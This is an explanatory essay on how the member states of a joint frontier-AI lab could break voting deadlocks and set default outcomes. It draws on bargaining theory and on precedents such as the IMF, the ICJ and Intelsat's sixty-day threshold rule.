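# When member states of a joint AI lab cannot agree: breaking deadlock and setting the default outcome

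## What deadlock in a joint AI lab is, and what a default outcome is

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states own and govern together to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The member states pay for it, share what it produces and vote on what it does next. A deadlock occurs when they need a decision and no option can win the votes or consents that their rules require. The default outcome is what happens while they remain without a decision. The lab may carry on as before, parts of it may stop, or the partnership may end. Economists who study bargaining call the default outcome the reversion point.

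Proposals for joint AI labs are often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but people use the label for different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 proposals and three existing projects, which range from an institute for testing models to a scheme for securing European computing power. Only a joint project to build frontier models is a joint AI lab. An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear facilities, is not one, because it would police labs without owning one. A lab is also not joint just because it has public backing. In June 2026 the European Commission selected a consortium to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, but an Italian company, Domyn, leads it (Pala, *EU supports building large-scale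 multilingual AI model*, 2026).

### What the members decide together

The most basic decision is whether to start a training run, the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Deploying the finished model is a separate decision, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes two checks by national regulators, one before a company trains a frontier model and one before it deploys the model. In a joint lab, the members' own board would carry out both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a national project, would also let a board of technical experts refuse any expansion of a system's permissions.

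Releasing the weights to the public is a more serious step than deployment, because the members cannot later vote to take back copies that outsiders have downloaded. The members also have to agree on safety rules and a budget, and they have to renew the budget regularly even if no one wants to reopen the argument.

A charter can sort these decisions by how much agreement each one needs. The fullest attempt is the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The draft requires two thirds of the votes for a list of "major decisions", including deployment, the release of weights, limits on the values that developers train into the model, amendments and enforcement.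 All other decisions need a simple majority. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could order one alone, within a safety policy that two thirds must first approve. The list is deliberately short because the plan's core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions. This means fewer decisions can deadlock, but smaller members lose their say over everything else.

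### An example lab

Suppose a lab has three member states. A holds 50 percent of the votes, B holds 30 and C holds 20. Major decisions, including starting a training run, need two thirds of the votes.

| Members in favour | Share of votes | Result on a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | passes |
| A and B | 80% | passes |
| A and C | 70% | passes |
| B and C | 50% | fails |
| A alone | 50% | fails |
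| B alone | 30% | fails |
| C alone | 20% | fails |

A member or group needs more than one third of the votes to block a proposal. A has enough votes to do this alone. B falls just short at 30 percent, and C cannot block alone either. Together, B and C hold half the votes, so they can block A. A major proposal therefore needs the support of A and at least one of the other two to pass.

Small changes in vote shares or the threshold can change which groups win, or have no effect. If the threshold were "more than half", the same groups would win and lose, because A alone has exactly 50 percent. With two more points, A could win every simple-majority vote alone, as the United States could in Forethought's draft. At a threshold of 75 percent, A and C together would no longer have enough votes, and B would gain a veto. Above 80 percent, every member would have a veto.

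Under a unanimity rule the shares stop mattering altogether. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building, gives Europe about 46 percent of the votes and each of the other six about 9. Its budget nonetheless requires unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), so the holder of 9 percent can block it as surely as the holder of 46. (The overview is a self-described rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, and its details deserve some caution.)

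### Lost votes, delays and breaches

Suppose the example lab has reserved a data centre from 1 October. A wants to use it for a larger training run, while B and C want to use it to test the existing model. The lab is deadlocked because each plan has 50 percent of the votes but needs two thirds, and the reservation starts on 1 October whether or not the members agree.

Losing a vote is different from deadlock. If C proposes to publish the model's weights and A and B vote against it with 80 percent of the votes, the weights stay unpublished and the lab can go on working. A useful test is whether anything expires, stops or runs out if the members leave the question alone. If nothing does, the failed proposal is usually not a deadlock.

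The line is harder to draw in practice, because members will disagree about whether a decision is needed. If A proposes publication and B and C refuse, the count is again 50 to 50. A may say that the lab is deadlocked, especially if the charter offers a remedy for deadlock that A expects to go its way. B and C will answer that A lost the vote. A charter with such remedies therefore has to specify what triggers them, such as a number of failed votes or a missed deadline.

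Delay differs from deadlock because an option may already have enough votes to pass, but the members have not yet voted on it, perhaps because they are waiting for safety results or for a parliament to approve the money. The two can look identical from outside. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported in January that a European initiative was due to launch in late March; what appears to be the same project launched in December. An observer cannot tell from the dates alone whether its founders disagreed or were merely slow.

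A breach occurs when the rules produce an outcome and a member ignores it. If A starts the run in October with only its own votes, the lab has an enforcement problem, which a tie-breaking device can't fix. But a long deadlock gives a member a motive to go ahead alone, and the vote on punishing it can then deadlock too. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds majority for enforcement decisions. Under the same rule in the example lab, A could block any action against itself.

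### The outcome that holds when nobody decides

Every charter has a default outcome, even if it never mentions one, because after a failed vote the lab's computers are either running or idle. If the charter does not specify which, the outcome will depend on the terms of the last budget, the habits of the staff, or which member hosts the data centre.

Older organisations show how much an unwritten default can decide. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needs 85 percent of the votes to change its members' quotas, on which their voting power is based, and the United States alone holds enough votes to block a change. According to Forethought's overview, that threshold currently blocks reform, so the old quotas stay in force. The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, and the overview describes the result of this strict rule as "gridlock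 by default". When the Council fails to agree, it issues no binding resolution, so it does not order the parties to a conflict to stop what they are doing.

Three kinds of default matter most for a joint AI lab. A *freeze* stops specified activities but keeps the organisation and its assets. The lab might halt training, for example, but keep its staff and buildings and continue guarding its model weights. *Continuation* lets activities go on as last authorised, so the lab finishes the training run that the members approved, spends at last year's rate and keeps serving the model already in use. *Dissolution* ends the organisation, and the members divide, sell or destroy what it owned.

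A lab can have different defaults for different activities. A rule that forbids new training runs without a fresh vote freezes training but keeps the deployed model in service, which is continuation. Members can also disagree about what "as last authorised" covers. If they approved a programme of ever larger runs, A will argue that the next run already has permission, and B and C will say that each run needs its own.

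The same members, with the same opinions and voting threshold, can reach opposite outcomes depending on which question the charter puts to the vote. In the October quarrel, A favoured the run, B and C opposed it, and the threshold was two thirds. If the charter requires approval before any run starts, A's 50 percent falls short and the run does not happen. If scheduled runs proceed unless the members vote to stop them, B and C's combined 50 percent falls short and the run goes ahead. Whoever drafts that rule therefore decides the outcome of every future tie on the subject, possibly without noticing.

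### Where the evidence comes from, and how far it carries

No group of states yet runs a frontier lab jointly. The nearest candidate is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven states and the European Commission launched in December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*), and the consortium of states that will own it is still in preparation (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*). Elsewhere the idea remains a proposal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership among countries that risk depending on the two leading AI powers. In October 2026, The News International relayed a report that the head of OpenAI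 had presented a single international consortium to his staff as one of three possible futures (*Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*).

The available evidence therefore comes from bodies that share some features of a joint lab. ITER and CERN are expensive technical projects with states as members. Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded by states, ran a commercial service, which is why Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents it as a better precedent than CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project. Like A, B and C, companies that own a joint venture need each other's consent but have their own interests. Companies can usually take a dispute to a court that has power over both sides, but sovereign states often cannot.

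The comparison is weakest on speed. The IAEA dates from 1957 but, according to Forethought's overview, took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968. Belfield acknowledges that the wider nuclear regime took decades to build. By contrast, he wrote in 2024 that the few companies able to carry out frontier AI training runs did so once or twice a year. At that pace, a twelve-month deadlock over training would set a lab back one or two generations of models. A year's dispute also harms a half-built reactor project, but it does not make the reactor obsolete. The harm from a standstill depends on whether anyone outside the lab is still racing. Under Forethought's plan, members ban frontier training outside the project, and the ability to pause for a few months is listed as a benefit. In either case, the older bodies can show how deadlock-breaking mechanisms work, but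 their deadlines are a poor guide for an AI lab.

Copying is a harder problem, because a member that holds the weights and enough computing power has the model, whereas taking a fusion reactor's files home would not give it a reactor. A freeze binds such a member only as far as it chooses to comply, and "dividing" the weights on dissolution could leave A, B and C with one complete copy each. Belfield gives a reason to take the nuclear analogy seriously: training needs huge, visible data centres, and only one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain. This is a fair point about training, but it helps much less once the weights exist, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Forethought's draft tries to address this by encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, "if technically feasible".

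The military value of AI could also make deadlock more likely, because states accept majority votes less readily on weapons than on postal rates or physics experiments. Forethought's overview cites a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, which found that small organisations and security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity. A joint AI lab could easily be both. If its founders followed that pattern, they would give every member a veto, and the lab would deadlock more often than the example lab with its two-thirds rule. However, in its work on Intelsat, Forethought expects AGI's uses to be mainly commercial, which would make members less likely to insist on a veto. The record of Intelsat or CERN becomes a less useful guide as members come to see the lab's models as weapons.

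### The order in which a deadlocked body meets the devices

When a vote fails, the simplest remedies are in the voting rules. A chair may have a casting vote to decide a tie, or the threshold may fall after a set number of days. The next remedies are procedural rules, which may let a proposal pass unless someone objects before a deadline, or pass despite the objection of a member accused of a breach. If the members still cannot settle the matter, they escalate it to ministers or heads of government, and some questions go to technical experts, mediators or arbitrators. A body with two equal members reaches this stage sooner because it has no third member to break a tie.

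Meanwhile the financial year ends, and if the charter provides for a provisional budget, that budget determines how long the members can keep negotiating. A mandate with an expiry date may lapse before they finish. The last stage is separation, in which one member buys out another or all of them wind up the lab. Few disputes should get that far, but a default outcome applies from the first failed vote, so the lab is already either running or stopped while the members negotiate at every later stage.

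## How the default outcome shapes the bargaining

A member deciding how to vote compares the proposal with what will happen if the proposal fails. The default outcome therefore affects the bargaining even when the members reach agreement. A member will accept an offer it dislikes if the default is bad enough for it, but can refuse almost anything if the default suits it.

### One offer, take it or leave it

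The standard model of this effect comes from research on local public spending. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) describe an agenda setter, an official such as a school superintendent who alone can put a budget to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's spending or no spending at all. The setter cannot change the fallback but knows what it is and what the voters want, and so proposes the largest budget that a majority likes at least as well as the fallback.

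The example lab can face the same situation. Suppose its members choose a pace of development on a scale from 0 (a complete stop) to 10 (the fastest development possible). A's preferred pace, or ideal point, is 9, B's is 4 and C's is 2. Each member likes an outcome less the further it is from that member's ideal point, in either direction. Only A can make a proposal, and it makes just one. As before, A needs the support of either B or C, and it will turn to B because B never insists on a slower pace than C would.

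To find A's best proposal, measure the distance from the default to B's ideal point and go the same distance beyond it. With a default of 0, B is 4 points from what it wants. A pace of 8 is also 4 points away, so B finds 8 exactly as good as 0. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so A proposes 8 and wins. (If B refused ties, A could offer 7.9.)

| Default | What B will accept | A's best proposal | Outcome |
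|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | none | 6 |
| 10 | anything | 9 | 9 |

Oddly, in the first two rows, the outcome moves closer to what A wants (from 5 to 8) when the default moves further from it (from 3 to 0). A dislikes a complete stop much more than B does, but in this model B has to choose between the stop and A's offer. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one they all consider too expensive.

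A default of 10 is too fast even for A. B prefers 9 to 10, so A can propose 9, its ideal point, and get it. (In Romer and Rosenthal's basic model, the setter always wants more money and would stay at 10, but they also consider a setter with an ideal point, and that version fits A.) An extreme default at either end therefore helps the proposer, whereas a default of 4 gives B exactly what it wants.

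A's advantage also depends on being the only proposer. If B alone could make proposals and the default were 0, B would propose 4, and A would accept because 4 is closer to 9 than 0 is. If C alone could propose, the lab would end up at 2. Founders who choose a complete stop as the default should therefore look carefully at who can put proposals to a vote.

Romer and Rosenthal used their model to warn about a bill that Congress was then considering. The bill aimed to eliminate waste by requiring a review of federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. They argued that it could instead increase waste in programmes that Congress would never allow to end, because agencies could use the prospect of a zero budget to win larger budgets.

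### A test in Oregon's schools

School districts in Oregon nearly met the model's conditions. A district could raise a certain amount without asking its voters but needed their approval each year to raise more. The law tied this amount to the district's finances in 1916 and let it grow by 6 percent a year. The fallback therefore varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to their current needs, and in many it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with low fallbacks would spend more.

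Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared Oregon's school budgets before and after a 1987 change in the law. Before the change, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars. This sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

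This supports the model's central claim about the direction of the effect, although other things may also have changed in Oregon in those years. The comparison with a joint AI lab is looser, because thousands of voters in a school district cannot easily organise a counter-offer, while B can quickly make one to A.

### Defaults that the members cannot change

With a default of 6, A wants to go faster but cannot find a second vote, while B and C want to go slower but cannot pass anything without A. The same is true of every default from 4 to 9, because any change would be worse either for A or for both B and C. Political scientists call such a range the gridlock interval. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applies this reasoning to the United States, where a simple majority is often not enough to pass a law, because it can take more votes to end a filibuster (a minority's delaying tactic in the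 Senate) or override a presidential veto. He therefore argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

The voting rule determines the width of the interval. If the example lab required unanimity, C could also block changes, and the interval would run from 2 to 9. If A could pass proposals alone, it would move any default to 9. Under the two-thirds rule, founders who expect most disputes to fall between 4 and 9 should probably worry more about the default than about exact vote shares.

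The problem gets worse if each decision becomes the default for the next one. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) describes a model of this situation by the economists Dziuda and Loeper, in which a left-leaning and a right-leaning legislator may fail to agree even on legislation that would benefit both, and may react slowly to economic shocks.

In the example lab, suppose the default pace is 4 and a rival outside the lab makes a sudden advance. B now thinks a pace of 7 would be right for the next six months. But if 7 becomes the new default, A will later refuse to return to 4, so B may vote against the faster pace even though it wants that pace now. B could safely vote yes if the decision expired after six months and the default went back to 4, which is one argument for sunset clauses.

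### When the other side can make a counter-offer

States rarely have to treat an offer as final. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two people who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, but only after a delay. A discount factor measures how patient each person is. At 0.95, a slice in the next round is worth 95 percent of the same slice now.

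Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, derives the result. Each proposer offers the other side just enough to make waiting pointless. Let *x* be the share that the first person keeps when proposing, and *y* the share that the second keeps when proposing. If the discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂, then *x* = 1 − δ₂*y* and *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

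*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If a patient person with a discount factor of 0.95 proposes first to an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.80, the patient person gets 0.20 divided by 0.24, or about 83 percent. The impatient person accepts the remaining 17 percent because waiting a round would bring only 21 percent, which is worth 80 percent of that, or about 17 percent, now. If the impatient person proposes first, that person gets 21 percent and the patient one gets 79, so patience matters far more than going first.

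The default affects which members can afford to be patient. Under a freeze, A loses the most from each month of delay, while C, which wants little development anyway, loses the least. Under continuation at a fast pace, A can wait comfortably while B and C watch the lab do what they object to. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.95 under continuation and 0.80 under a freeze, and B's are the other way round. If A proposes first, it gets 83 percent of whatever they are dividing under continuation, but only 21 percent under a freeze. These discount factors are invented, but the direction should hold as long as A is in more of a hurry than B. (A member that can carry on with a national programme may be able to wait under either default.)

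This differs from the agenda-setter model, in which a complete stop helped A, because B can now make a counter-proposal. Suppose A and B take turns making proposals while the lab stands still at 0, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. B can refuse a pace of 8 and propose 4 in the next round, which A will accept because it is much better than 0. B loses little by waiting one round, so in the first round it will accept nothing faster than 4.2. Whether a freeze helps the most ambitious member therefore depends on whether that member can make a final offer. It might be able to if the lab's data-centre reservation expired the next day, leaving no time for another round.

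In Rubinstein's model the two sides agree immediately, because both can work out how the bargaining would end. Agreement is less certain when the default has continuing costs and benefits. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds payoffs during the periods of disagreement and finds that fully informed, rational parties can still delay agreement. The length of the delay depends on those payoffs, not on the parties' discount factors. It is therefore important for a joint AI lab to know what each member gains or loses while the default is in force.

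A third member also makes the outcome harder to predict. Ray shows that when three people must all agree to a division, and each values the next round at more than half as much as the present one, the model no longer has a single solution but allows many divisions, including wasteful ones. Even with two people, 83 percent may be too much to demand. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave its participants unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. A model that included a tendency to refuse unequal offers fitted the data. B might therefore reject 17 percent because it finds the offer insulting.

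### Why lasting agreements can take longer

Theorists of international cooperation had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that states must first agree on which deal to enforce. If the deal will last for decades, even slightly better terms are worth a lot, so both sides have a reason to hold out for them.

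Fearon's model has two possible deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. The more they care about the future, the more each gains by getting its preferred deal and the less it gains by conceding today instead of next year. In Fearon's worked example, each state's preferred deal is worth 20 percent more to it than the other deal, and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. If they discount the future by only 5 percent a year, this falls to about 39 percent under his formula.

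Founders who expect a charter to settle control over frontier AI permanently would therefore have a strong reason to hold out for better terms. They would have less reason if they expected to renegotiate in two years. But delay hurts them if rivals outside the lab are advancing, and in Fearon's model parties agree sooner when disagreement hurts them more. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

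Fearon's result depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. He acknowledges that states can usually propose compromises, and that bargaining theory does not clearly establish whether long delays would persist if they did. The members of a joint AI lab can split computing time or choose an intermediate pace, but they cannot half-release a set of model weights, so his model seems to fit a dispute over release better than one over the budget.

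Fearon also reviews case studies of negotiations on arms, trade and finance. In many of them, disagreement over who would back down was at least as great an obstacle as the fear of cheating. He cautions that this evidence is selective, because states seldom negotiate seriously unless they already think they can enforce the result.

### The joint-decision trap

An organisation can also become stuck with a policy that worked when its members adopted it. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) examines this problem in West German federalism and in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. It focuses on systems where the central body needs direct consent from all, or nearly all, of its member governments.

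Scharpf's explanation is based on a change in the default outcome. When governments first negotiate a joint policy, failure to agree leaves each of them free to act alone, so each will join only if it expects to benefit. Once the policy exists and leaving is no longer realistic, failure to agree keeps the policy in force. As circumstances change, the policy becomes less suitable, but a single member that still prefers it can prevent reform.

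The Community's farm policy was his main European example. France wanted access to the German market for its farmers, and Germany wanted to protect its own farmers' high prices. They settled on an open market with guaranteed prices close to the German level, which encouraged farmers to produce more than they could sell. The cost of the guarantees rose from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting unit) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, yet the policy survived.

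Some reform came in 1984, when the Community was running out of money. Raising more revenue also required unanimity, so Britain and West Germany, the two large net contributors, could demand changes in return for their consent. The default on farm policy was continuation, but the default on revenue was a shortage of funds, which gave critics of the farm policy leverage they had lacked before. The members introduced milk quotas but did not remove the incentives for overproduction.

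Scharpf also identified the danger that members may give up the power to act individually and then fail to agree on joint action, leaving nobody able to deal with an urgent problem. Forethought's plan would deliberately create this risk by banning frontier training outside the project. If members then deadlocked over how to respond to a dangerous model, none of them could build its own frontier system to study the problem.

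Scharpf thought that governments could sometimes escape the joint-decision trap if they saw themselves as solving a common problem rather than only bargaining for their own benefit. A shared sense of vulnerability could encourage this, as it had in some of Europe's smaller states. Fear of an AI accident might have a similar effect, but only if the members agreed on what was dangerous. Scharpf warned that where trust is weak, governments can easily mistake an honest disagreement about goals for a betrayal.

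### What the models leave out

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the agenda-setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The 1978 version covers a single vote with no uncertainty, coalitions or vote trading. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, considered uncertain turnout and a series of elections, but a joint AI lab would face different complications.

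The most important is uncertainty about risk. The example treats the members' ideal points as fixed, but B may prefer a pace of 4 only because it thinks the next model could be dangerous. If safety tests reassured B and its ideal point moved to 7, the gridlock interval would shrink to between 7 and 9. The members would then replace a default of 6, which they previously could not change, with a proposal of 8. Alarming results could instead persuade A to slow down. Waiting can therefore be useful in a way that Rubinstein's and Fearon's models do not capture, because the members may learn something that ends the dispute. They may also disagree about what the tests mean.

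Side payments can make agreement possible inside the gridlock interval. A might offer B a larger share of the lab's computing time in return for accepting a faster pace. The German federal government often bought the states' consent this way, according to Scharpf, and its share of total tax revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983. Such payments resolve the immediate dispute but give members a reason to object again.

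The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon notes that a government may need to win over its own ministries and interest groups before it can make a new offer, which helps explain why states often repeat old positions instead of moving towards a compromise. Scharpf found that the ministers responsible for a policy and the ministers who paid for it had different interests. In the example lab, B's science minister might accept a pace of 5 that its defence minister or parliament would reject, and A would have trouble telling whether B was bluffing.

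## Casting votes and voting thresholds that fall with time

A casting vote lets the chair, or another officer, decide when the votes for and against a proposal are equal. It works only if a simple majority is enough to pass the proposal. If a proposal needs two thirds and gets 60 percent, there is no tie to break. If a member with a veto votes no, an extra yes from the chair doesn't override the veto.

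In the example lab, A has exactly as many votes as B and C together, so ties on ordinary questions will be common. Giving the chair a casting vote would settle them, but it would also give the chair's state a lot of power. If A's representative were the chair, A could win every simple-majority vote alone. With a chair from B or C, those two states could outvote A whenever they agreed. A casting vote would not help in the October quarrel over the training run, because the run needs two thirds of the votes.

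### Ties at the UN, the IMF and the International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly has no casting vote. Under its rules of procedure, a tied proposal in the full Assembly goes to a second vote within 48 hours, and if that is also tied, the proposal fails. This favours members who prefer the status quo. The Assembly can tolerate such a rule because most of its resolutions are not binding.

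The IMF's Managing Director chairs its Executive Board and, under the Fund's Articles of Agreement, votes only to break a tie. This power has almost no practical effect, because the members hold millions of votes in unequal amounts, which makes an exact tie very unlikely. Forethought's overview adds that the board rarely votes formally. The casting vote also cannot resolve the deadlock over quotas, because quota changes need a supermajority.

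A court cannot easily leave a case undecided, because the parties are waiting for a judgment. Article 55 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice therefore gives the court's president a casting vote. The court normally has 15 judges, but an even number can remain when judges die, fall ill or do not sit, as happened in two of its best-known cases.

In the first, Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, including its policy of apartheid there. The court had accepted jurisdiction in 1962 by eight votes to seven. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to dismiss the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal interest of their own, so the court never ruled on apartheid. Many African and Asian governments were outraged, and historians often cite the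 judgment to explain why newly independent states avoided the court for years. The General Assembly voted to end South Africa's mandate over the territory a few months after the judgment.

The judges also split seven to seven on the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui broke the tie. In the decisive paragraph, the court found that using such weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph, some thought the court should have condemned nuclear weapons without exception, while others objected for the opposite reason. Critics complained that the court had left the hardest question open. The court's standing suffered less than in 1966, perhaps because the opinion was advisory and no party had lost a case.

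A joint AI lab would probably face the 1966 problem more often than the 1996 one. If the chair came from A and broke a tie in favour of a larger training run, B and C would see the decision as A's will, regardless of why the chair made it, and would have less reason to respect it.

### Rotating chairs and independent directors

Members can rotate the chair so that no one keeps the casting vote permanently. This works fairly well for decisions that recur and that a later chair can reverse, such as how to divide computing time, but badly for releasing model weights, because a member that chairs for one year can make a choice that no later chair can undo. Rotation also encourages delay, since a member due to take the chair in January will be in no hurry to settle a tied question in November.

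Another option is to give the deciding vote to an independent director who represents none of the members. The owners of the oil company TNK-BP tried to do this by adding independents to its board. Neither side can be sure of winning the director's vote, so both have some reason to make moderate proposals. But the members must first choose the director. If the appointment needs everyone's consent, it can also deadlock, and if it does not, the losing side will doubt that the director is independent. The founders should therefore fill the post, and name a substitute, before the first dispute arises.

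If A has 50 percent of the votes and needs two thirds, one extra board vote from the independent cannot supply the missing sixth. The charter would have to let the independent decide any major question on which the members had failed to reach a decision, and governments that regard frontier AI as a military asset may be unwilling to give one person that much power.

### Intelsat's sixty-day rule

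One way to deal with a missed supermajority is to lower the threshold after a set time. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, did this on certain questions if its governing committee had not reached a decision after sixty days.

The rule came out of an unequal negotiation, in which the United States had a large lead in satellite technology. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they couldn't. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans accepted American dominance in an interim agreement, on the condition that everyone would negotiate a permanent one later.

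The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each participant votes equal to its quota, which was its share of the costs. The American quota was 61 percent (Forethought gives 60.1). The committee had to try to act unanimously. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so the United States could decide those alone.

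Fourteen kinds of decision had a higher threshold, including the choice of satellite system, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and amendments. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States began with 61 percent of the vote, so the threshold was 73.5 percent. The other members together had only 39 percent, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States.

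After sixty days the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, but only for decisions that would hold up the satellites if delayed. These were the type of satellite system for basic global coverage, which the members hoped to achieve in late 1967, and budget categories, contracts and launches connected with that goal or with the first satellites. The margin stayed at 12.5 for charges, quotas, the terms of withdrawal and amendments, where a quick decision mattered less.

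### Whose votes the United States needed

The quotas in the annex show what the two margins meant in practice. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. The other European signatories had smaller shares.

| Members voting with the United States | Their combined votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
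| Britain | 8.4 | no | no |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | no | yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | no | yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | yes | yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 14.6 | yes | yes |

For the first sixty days, the United States needed some European support, because the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan left it four points short. After that, the required margin fell, and those three countries' votes were exactly enough. The Europeans together had 30.5 percent, and blocking a decision at the lower margin took more than that. This was probably deliberate, and Forethought describes the lower figure as a way to stop the Europeans from blocking something permanently.

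The United States still could not act alone, or even with Britain, whose votes left it a tenth of a point short. If the Europeans stayed united, any one of the other three members could block a decision by joining them. Japan had only 2 percent of the votes, but if it sided with the Europeans, the United States would have had just 6.5 points of support. To keep blocking a decision, the Europeans therefore had sixty days to win over one more member.

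This balance shifted as new members joined. The agreement reduced everyone's quota in proportion, up to a combined share of 17 percent for the newcomers, which kept the American share just above half, but the margins of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed the same. Once newcomers held a little over 4 percent, the Europeans could no longer block a decision, even in the first sixty days, if all the other members backed the United States. But Canada, Australia and Japan no longer had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed a newcomer's support to override a united Europe. Founders who choose a threshold to produce a particular balance should check how that balance would change as membership grows.

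The United States also had an advantage in setting the agenda, because the private American company that cast its votes, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), managed the system. Comsat prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose which large contracts to put to the committee. Its position resembled that of the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, although the other members could bargain with Comsat before they voted.

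According to Forethought, most decisions were unanimous, and the committee took most of them without a vote. This is weaker evidence for the sixty-day rule than it seems, because unanimity could mean either that the members simply agreed or that the Europeans expected to lose a vote in two months and settled for what they could get.

The Europeans seem to have been dissatisfied. Before the permanent agreement, their aerospace industry association complained that Europe supplied 28 percent of Intelsat's capital and received less than 4 percent of its spending. Abbott Washburn, who took part in the renegotiation, recalled in COMSAT History's interview *Abbott Washburn* that the organisation had been "very much a creature of the United States". The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and ended Comsat's management after a transition. The interim rule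 kept the project moving, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, but the outvoted side could reopen the terms on a set date.

### A falling threshold in the example lab

Lowering the voting threshold can change the outcome only if it lets a new group of members win. In the example lab, no threshold from two thirds down to "more than half" does so. A threshold of "at least half" would make things worse, because A could order a training run on Monday and B and C could cancel it on Tuesday.

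Suppose instead that major decisions need 75 percent of the vote for the first sixty days and two thirds after that. B can block a decision until day 61, when A and C can pass it with their combined 70 percent. B is in the position of the Europeans, and C is in that of Canada, Australia and Japan.

This rule lets a majority overcome one member's objection, but it doesn't help when no majority supports a proposal. If A and C want to build the next data centre in C's territory and B wants it in its own, B can block them for at most sixty days. In the October quarrel, B and C both oppose the larger run, so the deadlock remains.

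### Does the favoured side just wait?

A falling threshold may give A and C no reason to compromise with B, since they will win on day 61 anyway. Whether they wait depends on how much they lose from the delay. Suppose A values its preferred site at 100, and a compromise that puts some of the machines in B's territory at 80. If a sixty-day delay reduces the value of the preferred site by 5 percent, waiting is worth 95 to A, and A will wait. If the delay reduces it by 25 percent, waiting is worth only 75, and A will take the compromise.

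But B can make the same calculation. If B expects to lose, it can offer a smaller compromise that is worth 95 to A, and the two can settle at once, as in Rubinstein's model. The objection is right that a falling threshold favours A and C, but they may get most of the benefit without waiting.

Delays are more likely when B misjudges how C will vote, or when B's government would rather lose a vote than tell its parliament that it gave in. B may also use the waiting period to offer C something better. This is a good reason to have one, since B would have no chance to do so if the lower threshold applied from the first day.

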